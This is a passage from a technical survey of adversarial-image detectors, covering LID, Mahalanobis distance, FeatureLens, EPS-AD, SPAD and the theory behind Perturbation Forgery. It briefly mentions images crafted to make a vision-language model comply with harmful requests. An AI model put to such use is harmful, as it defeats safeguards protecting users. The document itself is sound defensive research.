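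Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) still use Mahalanobis distance in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, applying it to adversarial images as well as machine-written text, hallucinations and watermarks. They object that the 2018 version assumes all classes share one covariance matrix, which may not be true, and that a few corrupted images among the supposedly natural ones can stretch the estimate until adversarial images seem to fit. Their version allows each class its own covariance matrix. It estimates the matrix from the most tightly clustered subset of images, often about three quarters of them, or discards single suspicious feature values and keeps the rest of the image. It still requires training a small classifier on the distances.

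### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two images can have the same density even if their neighbours are distributed very differently. Ma and colleagues give an example in which a natural and an adversarial point each have 50 nearby neighbours, at the same average distance and with the same kernel density, but the number of neighbours grows with distance at a different rate around each point.

On a line, doubling the radius around a point takes in about twice as many neighbours. On a flat sheet it takes in four times as many, and in ordinary space eight times as many. In general the count grows by $2^m$, where $m$ is the dimension, so the growth of the count reveals the dimension of the space around the point. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates it from the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

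$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour and $r_k(x)$ is the largest of these distances.

Suppose an image has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 4 and 8. Dividing by 8 and taking logarithms gives −2.08, −1.39, −0.69 and 0. Their average is −1.04, so the LID is 1/1.04, or about 0.96, and the neighbours are spread out much as they would be along a line. If the distances are 6, 7, 7.5 and 8, the logarithms are −0.29, −0.13, −0.06 and 0, the average is −0.12, and the LID is about 8.2. Here no neighbour is close and all four are at nearly the same distance, which is typical of a space with many dimensions.

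Adversarial images should have a higher LID than natural ones because an attack can change every pixel independently, whereas natural images vary in far fewer ways. The attack moves the image slightly off the surface of its class, so its neighbours come from several classes, which together span more dimensions than one class does. In the example with equal densities, the LID was about 1.5 for the natural point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

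Ma and colleagues computed LID at every layer of the classifier by comparing each image with a random batch of only 100 natural images, then combined the values with logistic regression. In their CIFAR-10 network, the difference in LID appeared only in the later layers and was largest at the output. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 when they trained each detector on FGSM images alone.

| Signal | FGSM | BIM, stopped early | BIM, long run | C&W |
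|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Uncertainty | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| LID | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

LID did best throughout and did not collapse as uncertainty did. Oddly, it scored no higher on FGSM, the attack it was trained on, than on the others. In this test, how far an attack moved the features apparently mattered more than whether LID was trained on it.

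### Images made to fool a different classifier

Density, uncertainty, Mahalanobis distance and LID all depend on how the defended classifier responds to the image. That response can be much weaker if the attacker made the image on another classifier and is relying on transfer. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) reported that LID is ineffective on such images.

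Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the loss on ImageNet in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*. Each detector used ResNet-50 features, and the attack was PGD.

| Detector | Made on ResNet-50, 4/255 | Made on ResNet-101, 4/255 | Made on ResNet-50, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| LID | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
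| Mahalanobis | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LiBRe | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

Changing the attack hurt detection much less than changing the classifier did. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained the detectors on FGSM instead of PGD on CIFAR-10, LID's AUROC on PGD images fell only from 0.92 to 0.90, and Mahalanobis distance stayed at 0.99. This is an easy test of unseen attacks, since FGSM and PGD are closely related.

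Part of the drop in the middle column is harmless, because some of the images made on ResNet-101 will have failed to fool ResNet-50, and a detector can safely miss those. Failed attacks probably also explain the low scores on a classifier that had been through adversarial training, where the AUROC on PGD images from CIFAR-10 was 0.59 for density and about 0.75 for LID and Mahalanobis distance. Attacks on such a classifier often fail, so its features change less. These misses would still matter to a service that wants to know who is attacking it.

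### Statistics of the pixels

A detector can look for traces of the noise in the picture itself, without using the classifier. Steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, deals with a similar problem, because a hidden message also changes many pixels by one or two levels. Its features typically count how often each combination of differences between neighbouring pixels occurs. Four neighbouring pixels in a clear sky might have the blue values 200, 201, 202 and 203, so the differences are all 1. If an attack adds 4, −4, 4 and −4, the values become 204, 197, 206 and 199, and the differences become −7, 9 and −7, which are rare in a smooth sky.

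Frequency statistics can also detect the same disturbance. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to changes between adjacent pixels (high frequencies). Most of the energy in a natural photograph is at low frequencies, and noise that varies from pixel to pixel adds energy at high ones.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, combine several such measurements. Their detector reduces each image to 51 numbers:

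- 9 describe the frequencies, including the share of energy in the low, middle and high bands.
- 39 describe how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and 36 of these count the directions of the changes.
- 2 describe the density of edges and the strength of texture.
- 1 is an MMD score that compares the image with a reference set of natural images.

A small classifier then uses the 51 numbers to label the image natural or adversarial. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine (SVM), a small neural network, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. When training and test images came from the same attack, XGBoost labelled at least 99.5% of images correctly for FGSM, PGD, C&W and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images.

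When the test attack differed from the training attack, accuracy fell more than AUROC did. The neural network trained on C&W images labelled 86.2% of the DAmageNet test set correctly, the lowest figure among the cross-attack tests, yet its AUROC was 0.992. It still ranked nearly all adversarial images above the natural ones, but the threshold learned from C&W images did not suit DAmageNet. A defender could probably recover much of the lost accuracy by using natural images to set the threshold at a tolerable false positive rate. XGBoost has the highest AUROC of the three classifiers, and Yang and colleagues name it the best, but the SVM is more accurate, averaging 96.9% over the four choices of training attack against 95.2% for XGBoost.

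They also offer a proof that natural and adversarial images are linearly separable in the space of the 51 numbers. The proof uses a separate dividing line for each natural image and its adversarial version. But a detector has to use one line for all images, and the proof doesn't show that such a line exists.

It is unclear how well FeatureLens would detect faint noise. Yang and colleagues tested it on images altered to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests, and its accuracy fell from 98.2% with an unlimited perturbation budget to 94.8% at 64/255 and 86.8% at 16/255. Even 16/255 is four times the budget that Wang and colleagues use for most attacks. Noise that follows edges and texture should be harder still to detect, since those parts of a photograph already contain a lot of high-frequency energy. The tests include none of the generator-based attacks that produce such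 noise. Ordinary editing, such as sharpening, can also add high-frequency energy, so a pixel-based detector may flag harmless images.

Yang and colleagues chose two detectors for comparison, both of which probe the classifier. One measures how hard it is to change the label the classifier gives an image, and the other compares patterns of active units. Both averaged between 82% and 86% on unseen attacks. The baselines don't include LID, Mahalanobis distance or a diffusion-based detector, so the results don't show whether 51 pixel statistics work better than the best older signals.

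### The expected perturbation score

EPS-AD, the detector by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, also works without the classifier, but it replaces hand-made statistics with a diffusion model. It uses the gradient of the log density, which gives the direction an image would have to change in to become more typical of natural images, and how steeply typicality rises in that direction. Statisticians call this gradient the score, which is different from the score a detector gives an image.

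If a number follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the gradient of its log-density at $x$ is $-(x-\mu)/s^2$. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the gradient at 120 is −0.2. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, the gradient at 102 is −2, which is ten times as large even though 102 is much closer to the mean. Similarly, a small change to an image produces a large gradient if natural images hardly vary in that direction. Adversarial noise should contain many such changes.

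Earlier work had used the length of this gradient at one noise level, and natural images did tend to have shorter gradients than adversarial ones. The two groups overlapped a great deal, however, and the result depended heavily on the level chosen. EPS-AD therefore averages over many levels:

1. It makes a series of noisy copies of the image, $x_t = \gamma_t x + \sigma_t z$, where $z$ is random Gaussian noise. As $t$ increases, $\gamma_t$ shrinks the image slightly and $\sigma_t$ adds more noise. Zhang, Liu and colleagues use the first 20 of 1,000 levels for CIFAR-10 and the first 50 for ImageNet, so the noise stays faint.
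2. A pre-trained diffusion model estimates the gradient of the log density at each copy. Diffusion models learn these gradients anyway, because they use them to remove noise.
3. The detector averages the gradients. The result is the expected perturbation score (EPS), $S(x) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\right]$, where $p_t$ is the distribution of natural images at noise level $t$. It is a list as long as the image itself.
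4. It does the same for a set of natural images and computes the squared MMD between their scores and the score of the test image.

When EPS-AD scores a single image, one of the two sets that MMD compares contains only that image. The average similarity among the natural images is the same for every test image, and the test image's similarity to itself is always 1, so the ranking depends only on the average similarity between the test image and the natural ones. EPS-AD thus works like Feinman's kernel density, but uses gradients from a diffusion model instead of the classifier's features.

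In 2023 its results were far better than those of the older methods. On ImageNet at 4/255, the AUROC rounded to 1.000 for all 12 attacks, including when PGD images were made on ResNet-101. At 1/255, the AUROC for PGD was 0.96, compared with 0.82 for the best of the four classifier-based detectors. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet even worked on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC above 0.96 for every attack at 2/255.

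The noisy copies contribute little to this, despite the name. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues computed the gradients without adding noise to the image, the AUROC at 1/255 fell by only about 0.02 on average. The kernel matters much more. It has the same form as SAMMD's kernel, with a network trained for the purpose on 10,000 natural images and 10,000 from each of two versions of FGSM. When they replaced the kernel with the plain length of the EPS, the AUROC for PGD at 1/255 dropped from 0.96 to 0.61. The kernel also needs the gradients. When they gave it raw images instead, the AUROC was about 0.71, even at 4/255.

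The theory behind the method is also weaker than the results. It assumes that natural images follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_x$ and that the attack adds a fixed perturbation $\varepsilon$. Under these assumptions, the attack shifts the gradients at noise level $t$ by about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_t^2}$ standard deviations when $\gamma_t$ is close to 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 and $\sigma_x$ is 0.5, the shift is 4 standard deviations without added noise, 1.8 when $\sigma_t$ is 1, and 0.4 when $\sigma_t$ is 5, so the lowest levels should work best. In ImageNet experiments with a version of FGSM, the AUROC was 0.57 with 5 levels, 0.99 with 20, 1.00 with 50 and 0.99 with 100. The theory explains the slight decline at 100 levels but not the poor result with 5. Perhaps the diffusion model's estimates are poor when there is almost no noise.

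Even a perfect AUROC here has limits, because each test used only 500 natural images. A detector that flags none of them could still have a false positive rate of about 0.6%, which is too high where attacks are rare. Feinman and Ma counted images with harmless random noise as natural, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not, so it is unclear how EPS-AD would treat a grainy photograph. EPS-AD is also slow, taking 2.4 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 0.02 to 0.07 seconds for the classifier-based detectors. Halving the width and height of the images cut EPS-AD's time to 0.8 seconds with almost no loss in detection performance.

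### What each detector requires

The detectors differ in whether they need access to the classifier's features, which a defender may not have, and in whether they need examples of particular attacks, which a defender may not want to depend on.

| Detector | Uses the classifier | Trains on attack images |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | Yes | No |
| Dropout uncertainty alone | Yes, with dropout | No |
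| Density and uncertainty combined | Yes | Yes |
| LiBRe | Yes, and fine-tunes it | No, uses random noise |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | Yes, to weight the layers |
| LID | Yes | Yes, to weight the layers |
| FeatureLens | No | Yes |
| Length of the EPS | No | No |
| EPS-AD | No | Yes, two versions of FGSM |

Only the length of the EPS needs neither, but it is unreliable. On ImageNet at 4/255, its AUROC was 0.998 for PGD but 0.72 for a version of BIM that limits the total size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. EPS-AD fixes this by training a kernel on FGSM, and the kernel also worked on the other attacks tested. None of those attacks used a generator or a diffusion model, so the tests don't show whether a kernel trained on FGSM would also recognise noise that gathers along edges and on the salient object. Wang and colleagues include EPS-AD among the baselines for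 Perturbation Forgery, which also starts from FGSM.

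## Training a detector on hand-made noise

A detector trained on one attack often recognises similar attacks but misses all others. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) measured this for faces in *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*. For each of five attacks, they trained XceptionNet, an image classifier, to separate natural faces from faces altered by that attack at a budget of 5/255. They then tested every network on 1,000 adversarial faces from each attack. The table gives the percentage that each network detected.

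| Trained on | FGSM | PGD | DIM | TIM | AdvMakeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.2 | 0 |
| PGD | 99.4 | 100 | 99.7 | 6.8 | 0 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| TIM | 71.3 | 85.8 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 0 |
| AdvMakeup | 22.1 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 98.5 |

FGSM, PGD and DIM are nearly interchangeable as training data. TIM also follows the gradient but first smooths it over neighbouring pixels, so its noise forms soft blotches instead of fine grain. The network trained on FGSM missed half of the TIM images, and those trained on PGD and DIM missed more than 90%. AdvMakeup uses a generator to paint make-up that misleads face recognition, and it evaded all four networks trained on gradient-based attacks. The table leaves out natural faces, so the false positive rates are unknown, although the low detection rates show that no network flagged everything.

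Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) had found much the same in *FaceGuard*. They trained an ordinary classifier on FGSM, PGD and DeepFool (another gradient-based attack) and tested it on equal numbers of natural and adversarial faces. It was 92% to 95% accurate on those three attacks and 69% accurate on AdvFaces, which uses a generator. On GFLM, which warps the face instead of adding noise, it was 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

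Their remedy was to train a generator alongside the detector. The generator produces perturbations that fool a face recognition system, and an extra term in its loss rewards it for producing different ones each time. This variety greatly improved detection. In a test on AdvFaces, a detector trained on the output of a finished generator got 52% of images right, while one trained as the generator was still changing got 99.8%. But this method needs a face recognition system to attack during training, and the detector depends on which perturbations the generator happens to produce.

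### Noise that no attack produced

Wang, Xian and colleagues use neither the generator nor the face recognition system. Their method, called SPAD in Wang and colleagues' later paper on Perturbation Forgery, trains on natural faces alone. It relies on self-perturbation, which adds hand-designed noise to half of the training faces and leaves the rest unchanged. The detector learns to label the noisy faces adversarial.

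The idea has a precedent in the detection of deepfakes, which are pictures or videos with a swapped or altered face. In *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022) make each training fake from a single natural face. They copy the face, change the colours or sharpness of one copy, resize and shift one copy slightly, and blend the two through a face-shaped mask. The result still looks like the same person but has the seams and colour mismatches of a real face swap. A classifier trained on natural faces and these blends reached an AUROC between 0.988 and 1.000 on four deepfake methods absent from its training. Shiohara and Yamasaki argue that a classifier trained on crude fakes can rely on the obvious flaws of one method, so fakes must be hard to spot to make it learn traces common to many methods. *FSBI* (2024) uses the same kind of blends and adds frequency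 features.

An adversarial image has no seam to imitate, so SPAD's designers had to decide what adversarial noise generally looks like. They assumed that gradient-based attacks leave similar noise because they share an algorithm. They imitate this noise with two patterns, both limited to 5/255. Point-wise noise changes each pixel by a separate random amount. Block-wise noise picks scattered points and changes all the pixels around each point by the same random amount. For example, if four adjacent pixels on a cheek have the red values 180, 181, 181 and 182, point-wise noise might add 4, −2, 1 and −5, giving 184, 179, 182 and 177. Block-wise noise might add 3 to all four, which preserves the differences between them and produces a faint blotch. Some training faces get the sum of the two patterns, clipped to the same limit.

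The evidence for this assumption is weaker than Wang, Xian and colleagues suggest. They sorted the noise from seven gradient-based attacks into seven clusters and report that every cluster mixes several attacks. But in their own figures, FGSM, MIM and TIM each have a cluster to themselves, and a fourth cluster is 98.6% PGD. Only BIM, DIM and RFGSM (FGSM with a random step first) mix substantially. Still, a detector only needs the noises to differ from natural images in similar ways, even if they can be told apart from one another, and the transfer results support that similarity for FGSM, PGD and DIM.

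For generator-based attacks the assumption is different. Face recognition relies heavily on the eyes, nose and mouth, so a generator that wants to change the result while keeping the face natural should leave small, soft-edged colour errors there. SPAD imitates these errors in four steps:

1. It computes how sharply the brightness changes around each pixel, using a standard edge filter called the Sobel operator.
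2. It uses facial landmarks to mark out the areas around the eyes, the tip of the nose and the mouth.
3. Within those areas it keeps pixels whose edge value exceeds 50, and selects between 1.6% and 4% of them at random. (The published pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, but the text and appendix agree on this version.)
4. It adds a small patch of graded colour, between 2 and 25 pixels on each side, at most of the selected pixels.

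The colour patches are much stronger than the other noise. The main text gives a magnitude of 5/255 for all self-perturbations, but the appendix gives 10 to 70 levels for the patches, which is up to 14 times as much.

### One suspicious region is enough

A colour error near one eye occupies a small part of the picture, so an ordinary classifier can easily miss it. XceptionNet's last convolutional layer divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid of regions and produces a list of features for each. The network normally averages the 49 lists before classifying the picture. SPAD instead computes a separate output for each region and takes the maximum.

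If 48 regions of a face score −2 for being adversarial and the region with the left eye scores 5, the average is −1.9 and the detector passes the face. It flags the face if it uses the maximum score instead. In tests on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity portraits, replacing the average with the maximum raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 on AdvMakeup and from 0.82 to 0.88 on AMT-GAN, which uses a generator to transfer make-up from another photograph. A vote across the 49 regions did slightly worse than averaging, since most regions of an adversarial face like this are normal.

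Taking the maximum also gives a natural face 49 chances to raise a false alarm. If each region had a 0.1% chance of scoring too high, and the regions were independent, the detector would flag 4.8% of natural faces. The real effect should be smaller because neighbouring regions are far from independent. However, Wang, Xian and colleagues report only AUROC for their full system, which doesn't show how it performs at a usable threshold.

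### Virtual outliers

A new attack may produce faces unlike any in training, however varied the hand-made noise is. SPAD therefore borrows a technique from *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which aims to make networks flag unfamiliar objects. A driving system trained to recognize cars and stop signs may confidently label a moose as one of them. Collecting pictures of every unfamiliar object is impossible, so *VOS* creates artificial examples in the network's features, which are far fewer than the pixels.

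"VOS: Learning What You Don't Know by Virtual Outlier Synthesis" fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each known class, draws samples from it, and keeps only those in regions of very low density. If a class had one feature with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the method might keep only samples below 4 or above 16. These virtual outliers lie just outside the known examples on every side, and no image corresponds to them. In one test on street and household objects, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar objects, the method wrongly accepted 48% of unfamiliar objects, compared with 57% for the best earlier method.

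In SPAD the only known class is natural faces. The extra loss is

$$L_{\text{uncertainty}} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\ln\left(1+e^{-s(v)}\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ln\left(1+e^{s(x)}\right)\right]$$

where $v$ is a virtual outlier, $x$ is the features of a natural face, and $s$ is an outlier score computed by a small added network. An outlier with a score of 2 contributes 0.13 to the loss, and one with a score of −2 contributes 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of outliers and lowers those of natural faces, which should draw a tighter boundary around the natural ones. SPAD multiplies this loss by 0.1 and adds it to the ordinary classification loss.

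The virtual outliers improve detection only slightly. Removing them lowered the AUROC by about 0.015 on AdvMakeup, 0.013 on AMT-GAN and at most 0.007 on the four gradient-based attacks in the same comparison. The gain is small perhaps because SPAD classifies new images with the max-pooling classifier alone and doesn't use $s$ after training, so the outliers can only help by influencing the features.

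### Which noise catches which attack

Wang, Xian and colleagues tested SPAD on 1,000 natural and 1,000 adversarial faces for each attack. On LFW, an older collection of news photographs, the AUROC was at least 0.997 for all eight gradient-based attacks. On CelebA-HQ, it was between 0.98 and 1.00 for six of them, 0.96 for TIM, and 0.92 for TIPIM, an attack designed to disguise a person's identity without visibly changing the face. Mahalanobis distance, the best of the older methods on many of these attacks, scored between 0.87 and 0.95 across the two datasets.

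Generator-based attacks were harder to detect. SPAD reached 0.97 on AdvMakeup, compared with 0.78 for the best competing method. On AMT-GAN it reached 0.90, slightly above the 0.88 from a detector of machine-generated faces that was trained on CelebA-HQ. SPAD also did well on physical attacks, with 0.998 for stickers, 0.986 for masks and 0.92 for eyeglasses.

The most informative experiment trains a plain XceptionNet on one kind of hand-made noise at a time. The table gives the AUROC on CelebA-HQ. The first and last rows come from the full system, with the max-pooling classifier and virtual outliers, so they have some advantage over the middle three.

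| Training noise | FGSM | TIM | TIPIM | AdvMakeup | AMT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real FGSM noise | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Point-wise only | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Block-wise only | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Colour patches only | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Training on point-wise noise gives almost the same results as training on real FGSM noise, with the same successes and failures. Random noise hardly affects a classifier, but that apparently doesn't matter here because this detector works from the pixels, unlike LiBRe, which also trains on random noise. The detector learns what the noise looks like, and at this level of detail random noise looks like FGSM noise.

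The same finding explains why one pattern isn't enough. Block-wise noise resembles TIM's soft blotches and detects them slightly better than the full system does, but it is worse on FGSM's grain. Only the colour patches do reasonably well on both generator-based attacks. So SPAD's success on an unseen attack depends on whether its designers came up with a pattern that resembles it. They had studied GAN-made faces before designing the patches, so they already had some idea of what AdvMakeup and AMT-GAN images might look like, even though the network had seen neither attack.

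The strength of the noise matters as well as its shape. In a separate experiment, a network trained on FGSM images at 5/255 caught every FGSM image at 10/255 and 15/255, but only 54% at 3/255 and 9% at 2/255. Training at 3/255 raised detection at 2/255 to 87%, but a network trained at 2/255 caught none of the images at that strength. A defender should therefore train on the faintest noise the network can learn from.

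The results may also be less stable than they look. When Wang and colleagues ran SPAD again for the later paper, its AUROC for TIPIM on LFW was 0.926, compared with 1.00 in the original. The smaller perturbation budget, 4/255 instead of 5/255, may explain some of the difference.

### Test images that fooled almost nothing

Wang, Xian and colleagues chose 5/255 as the budget for their tests and state that fewer than 1% of attacks on ArcFace, a widely used face recognition system, succeed at this level. In their appendix, they report the success rates for 7,484 adversarial faces from LFW. The ranges below cover two settings of ArcFace's matching threshold.

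| Attack | Success at 5/255 | Success at 10/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.01–0.03% | 0.05–0.08% |
| BIM | 0.05–0.08% | 30–38% |
| PGD | 0.11–0.24% | 26–34% |
| MIM | 0.41–0.90% | 42–50% |
| DIM | 0.84–1.72% | 83–87% |
| TIM | 0.09–0.15% | 26–34% |

So the claim is roughly right, although DIM exceeds 1% at the stricter threshold. At 5/255, one or two of the 7,484 FGSM faces fooled ArcFace. By these figures, attacks at the budget Wang, Xian and colleagues chose also succeed too rarely to matter, which is the reason they give for dismissing smaller budgets.

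These rates don't apply to the images used in the main tests. In the appendix, each attack step was as large as the whole 5/255 budget, so under BIM, which starts from the natural image, a pixel could only change by −5, 0 or +5. The main tests used ten steps of size 1, which they expect to make the attacks slightly more successful, but they give no success rates for those images. Finer steps can help an attack a lot, so the true rates could be well above 1%.

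If the success rates were close to those in the appendix, about 17 of the 1,000 DIM images in a test would have fooled ArcFace, and fewer than ten for each of the other attacks in the table. That is too few to measure how well SPAD catches successful attacks. The high AUROC shows that SPAD detects the noise attack software adds, whether or not the attack worked. It is also some evidence that SPAD would detect stronger attacks, since the FGSM experiment suggests that more noise is easier to detect. The evidence is weakest for attacks that succeed with faint noise.

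Failed attacks also make the comparison unfair to LID, which relies on changes in the classifier's features. Its AUROC on CelebA-HQ was below 0.60 for seven of the eight gradient-based attacks, far lower than in most tests on successful attacks.

Deb and colleagues ran a more convincing test in this respect. ArcFace matched 99.8% of pairs of photographs of the same person without an attack, 4.9% after PGD, and 0.17% after AdvFaces. FaceGuard missed 46 of 54,984 adversarial faces and wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 natural ones (0.3%). But some of the attacks altered the faces quite visibly, which would have made them easier to detect.

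### Faces from another collection

The SPAD paper acknowledges in its conclusion that a detector trained on LFW fails to detect adversarial faces made from CelebA-HQ, but it gives no figures. A likely reason is that the detector learns how noise differs from the natural texture of one collection, and sharp studio portraits have a different texture from compressed news photographs. The appendix calls the method "domain-agnostic" because it also works on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00. These results show that the method works on several kinds of image, but not that a detector trained on one kind will work on another.

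Self-blended images have a milder form of the same problem. Shiohara and Yamasaki's classifier had an AUROC above 0.98 on unfamiliar deepfake methods applied to familiar footage, but between 0.72 and 0.98 on five other video collections. FaceGuard transferred well between collections. Deb and colleagues trained it on one set of faces, and its average accuracy on three others was between 98.7% and 99.8%.

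The failure matters less to a defender than it would with a detector that needs real attacks, because SPAD can be retrained on a service's own natural images in five passes through the data, without running an attack or touching the face recognition system. The colour patches are harder to use on other kinds of images because they rely on facial landmarks. Wang, Xian and colleagues left them out for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested only gradient-based attacks on those datasets. Perturbation Forgery removes this dependence on faces and draws its noise from a distribution fitted to a real attack instead of designing it by hand.

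## The argument that one attack's noise can stand for all

Perturbation Forgery starts from the noise of one real attack, normally FGSM, and Wang and colleagues argue mathematically that one attack should be enough. They treat each attack's noise as a probability distribution and prove that all these distributions lie close together. Slightly altered copies of FGSM's distribution should then cover the noise of every other attack, and a detector that can tell those copies from natural images should recognise attacks it has never seen. The inequalities in the proof are correct after small repairs, but they hold equally for harmless noise, so they can't explain why the detector works.

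### Wasserstein distance

"Close" here means close in Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. For example, one distribution might put a third of its weight on each of 1, 2 and 3, and another a third on each of 2, 3 and 7. Moving the weight from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 7 gives an average move of 2, and no other plan gives a smaller average, so the 1-Wasserstein distance, $W_1$, is 2. The 2-Wasserstein distance, $W_2$, is the square root of the average squared move, which is $\sqrt{(1+1+16)/3}$, or about 2.45. Squaring gives long moves more weight.

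With images, each grain of earth is the whole list of noise values for one picture, so we also need a way to measure how far apart two lists are. One option is the largest difference at any single value, which is how the budget is measured. The other is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The choice matters a lot for pictures with thousands of values.

$W_1$ has a second definition, and the proof relies on it:

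$$W_1(P,Q) = \sup_{\|g\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[g(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[g(y)]$$

Here $g$ is any function whose output never changes faster than its input. We look for the $g$ whose averages under the two distributions differ most. In the example, $g(x) = -x$ gives averages of −2 and −4, a difference of 2, which matches the earth-moving answer. A detector's score is also a function of the image, so this definition links the distance between two distributions to how differently a detector can score them.

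### Modelling the noise as a Gaussian

Wang and colleagues assume that the noise of an attack follows a truncated Gaussian distribution:

$$\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 I_d), \quad \text{truncated to } [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^d$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the picture, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Before truncation, each value follows a bell curve with its own mean, listed in $\mu$, and a shared standard deviation $\sigma$. The identity matrix $I_d$ makes the values independent. Truncation removes everything beyond the budget $\epsilon$.

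The first version of the paper, *Detecting Adversarial Data via Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), justified this only by citing *VOS*, a work on unfamiliar objects that fits Gaussians to a network's features and does not deal with adversarial noise. The conference version adds an argument that starts by assuming natural images follow a Gaussian distribution. Adversarial images look the same and belong to the same classes, so they should follow one too. The noise is the difference between the adversarial and natural images, so it should also be Gaussian.

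The last step is wrong, because the difference between two Gaussian quantities need not be Gaussian when one depends on the other. Suppose a pixel's brightness follows a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 across many photographs. An attack reflects every value between 90 and 110 about the mean, so that 104 becomes 96, and leaves the others alone. The altered values follow the same bell curve as before, but the change is exactly zero in 32% of the photographs, which is impossible if the change follows a bell curve. The visual similarity doesn't support this step either, because a change of four levels is so small compared with the normal variation in brightness that the altered images would have nearly the same distribution whatever shape the noise had.

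FGSM's noise is about as far from Gaussian as bounded noise can be. At a budget of 4/255, nearly every value changes by exactly +4 or −4 levels. If +4 and −4 are equally common, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 4. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation, rounded to whole levels, gives +4 or −4 only 12% of the time, a smaller change 62% of the time, and a change over the budget 26% of the time. Iterative attacks produce different distributions. BIM with steps of 2 and a budget of 4 can produce only −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, apart from the effects of clipping.

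This doesn't sink the argument, since only half of the theorem uses the Gaussian.

### Theorem 1

The theorem concerns noise distributions that Wang and colleagues call proximal. Two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are proximal if there is a metric $D$ (a rule for measuring distance) and a number $r > 0$ such that $D(P,Q) < r$. Read literally, this definition excludes almost nothing. Noise that averages one level and noise that averages a million levels are proximal, because we can set $r$ to two million. The definition is restrictive only if we fix $r$ beforehand, so the size of the theorem's bound matters more than whether the distributions are called proximal.

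Let $\mathcal{P}_a$ be the set of all adversarial noise distributions. Theorem 1 gives two conditions, and Wang and colleagues treat either as sufficient for $Q_i$ and $Q_j$ to be proximal:

1. Both belong to $\mathcal{P}_a$.
2. Their means differ by less than some $\epsilon_\mu$ and their standard deviations by less than some $\epsilon_\sigma$.

The proof for two adversarial distributions goes by way of no noise at all. Let $Z$ be the distribution that always gives zero. A detour is never shorter than the direct route, so

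$$W_1(Q_i,Q_j) \le W_1(Q_i,Z) + W_1(Q_j,Z) \le \epsilon + \epsilon = 2\epsilon$$

Each value in an attack's noise is at most $\epsilon$ from zero, so the corresponding values in any two attacks' noise differ by at most $2\epsilon$. With a budget of 4/255, that is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale.

This is correct if we measure by the largest change to a single value, but not if we use Euclidean distance, because small changes across many values add up. A list of 3,072 values of ±4/255 has a Euclidean length of 0.87, so the bound becomes twice that, 1.74.

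For the second condition, the proof uses $W_2$ with Euclidean distance and a standard formula for two Gaussians:

$$W_2^2 = \|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2 + \mathrm{trace}\left(\sigma_i^2 I_d + \sigma_j^2 I_d - 2\left(\sigma_j^2\sigma_i^2 I_d\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

The trace adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Each of the $d$ entries is $\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2\sigma_i\sigma_j$, which is $(\sigma_i-\sigma_j)^2$, so

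$$W_2^2 = \|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2 + d\,(\sigma_i-\sigma_j)^2 \le \epsilon_\mu^2 + d\,\epsilon_\sigma^2$$

Suppose two noise distributions for CIFAR-10 have equal means and standard deviations of 2/255 and 3/255. The first term is then zero and the second is 3,072 × (1/255)², or about 0.047, so the distance is the square root of that, about 0.22. For a 299 × 299 photograph, which has 268,203 values, the same difference in standard deviation gives a distance of about 2.03. A radius that is small for one image size may therefore not be small for another.

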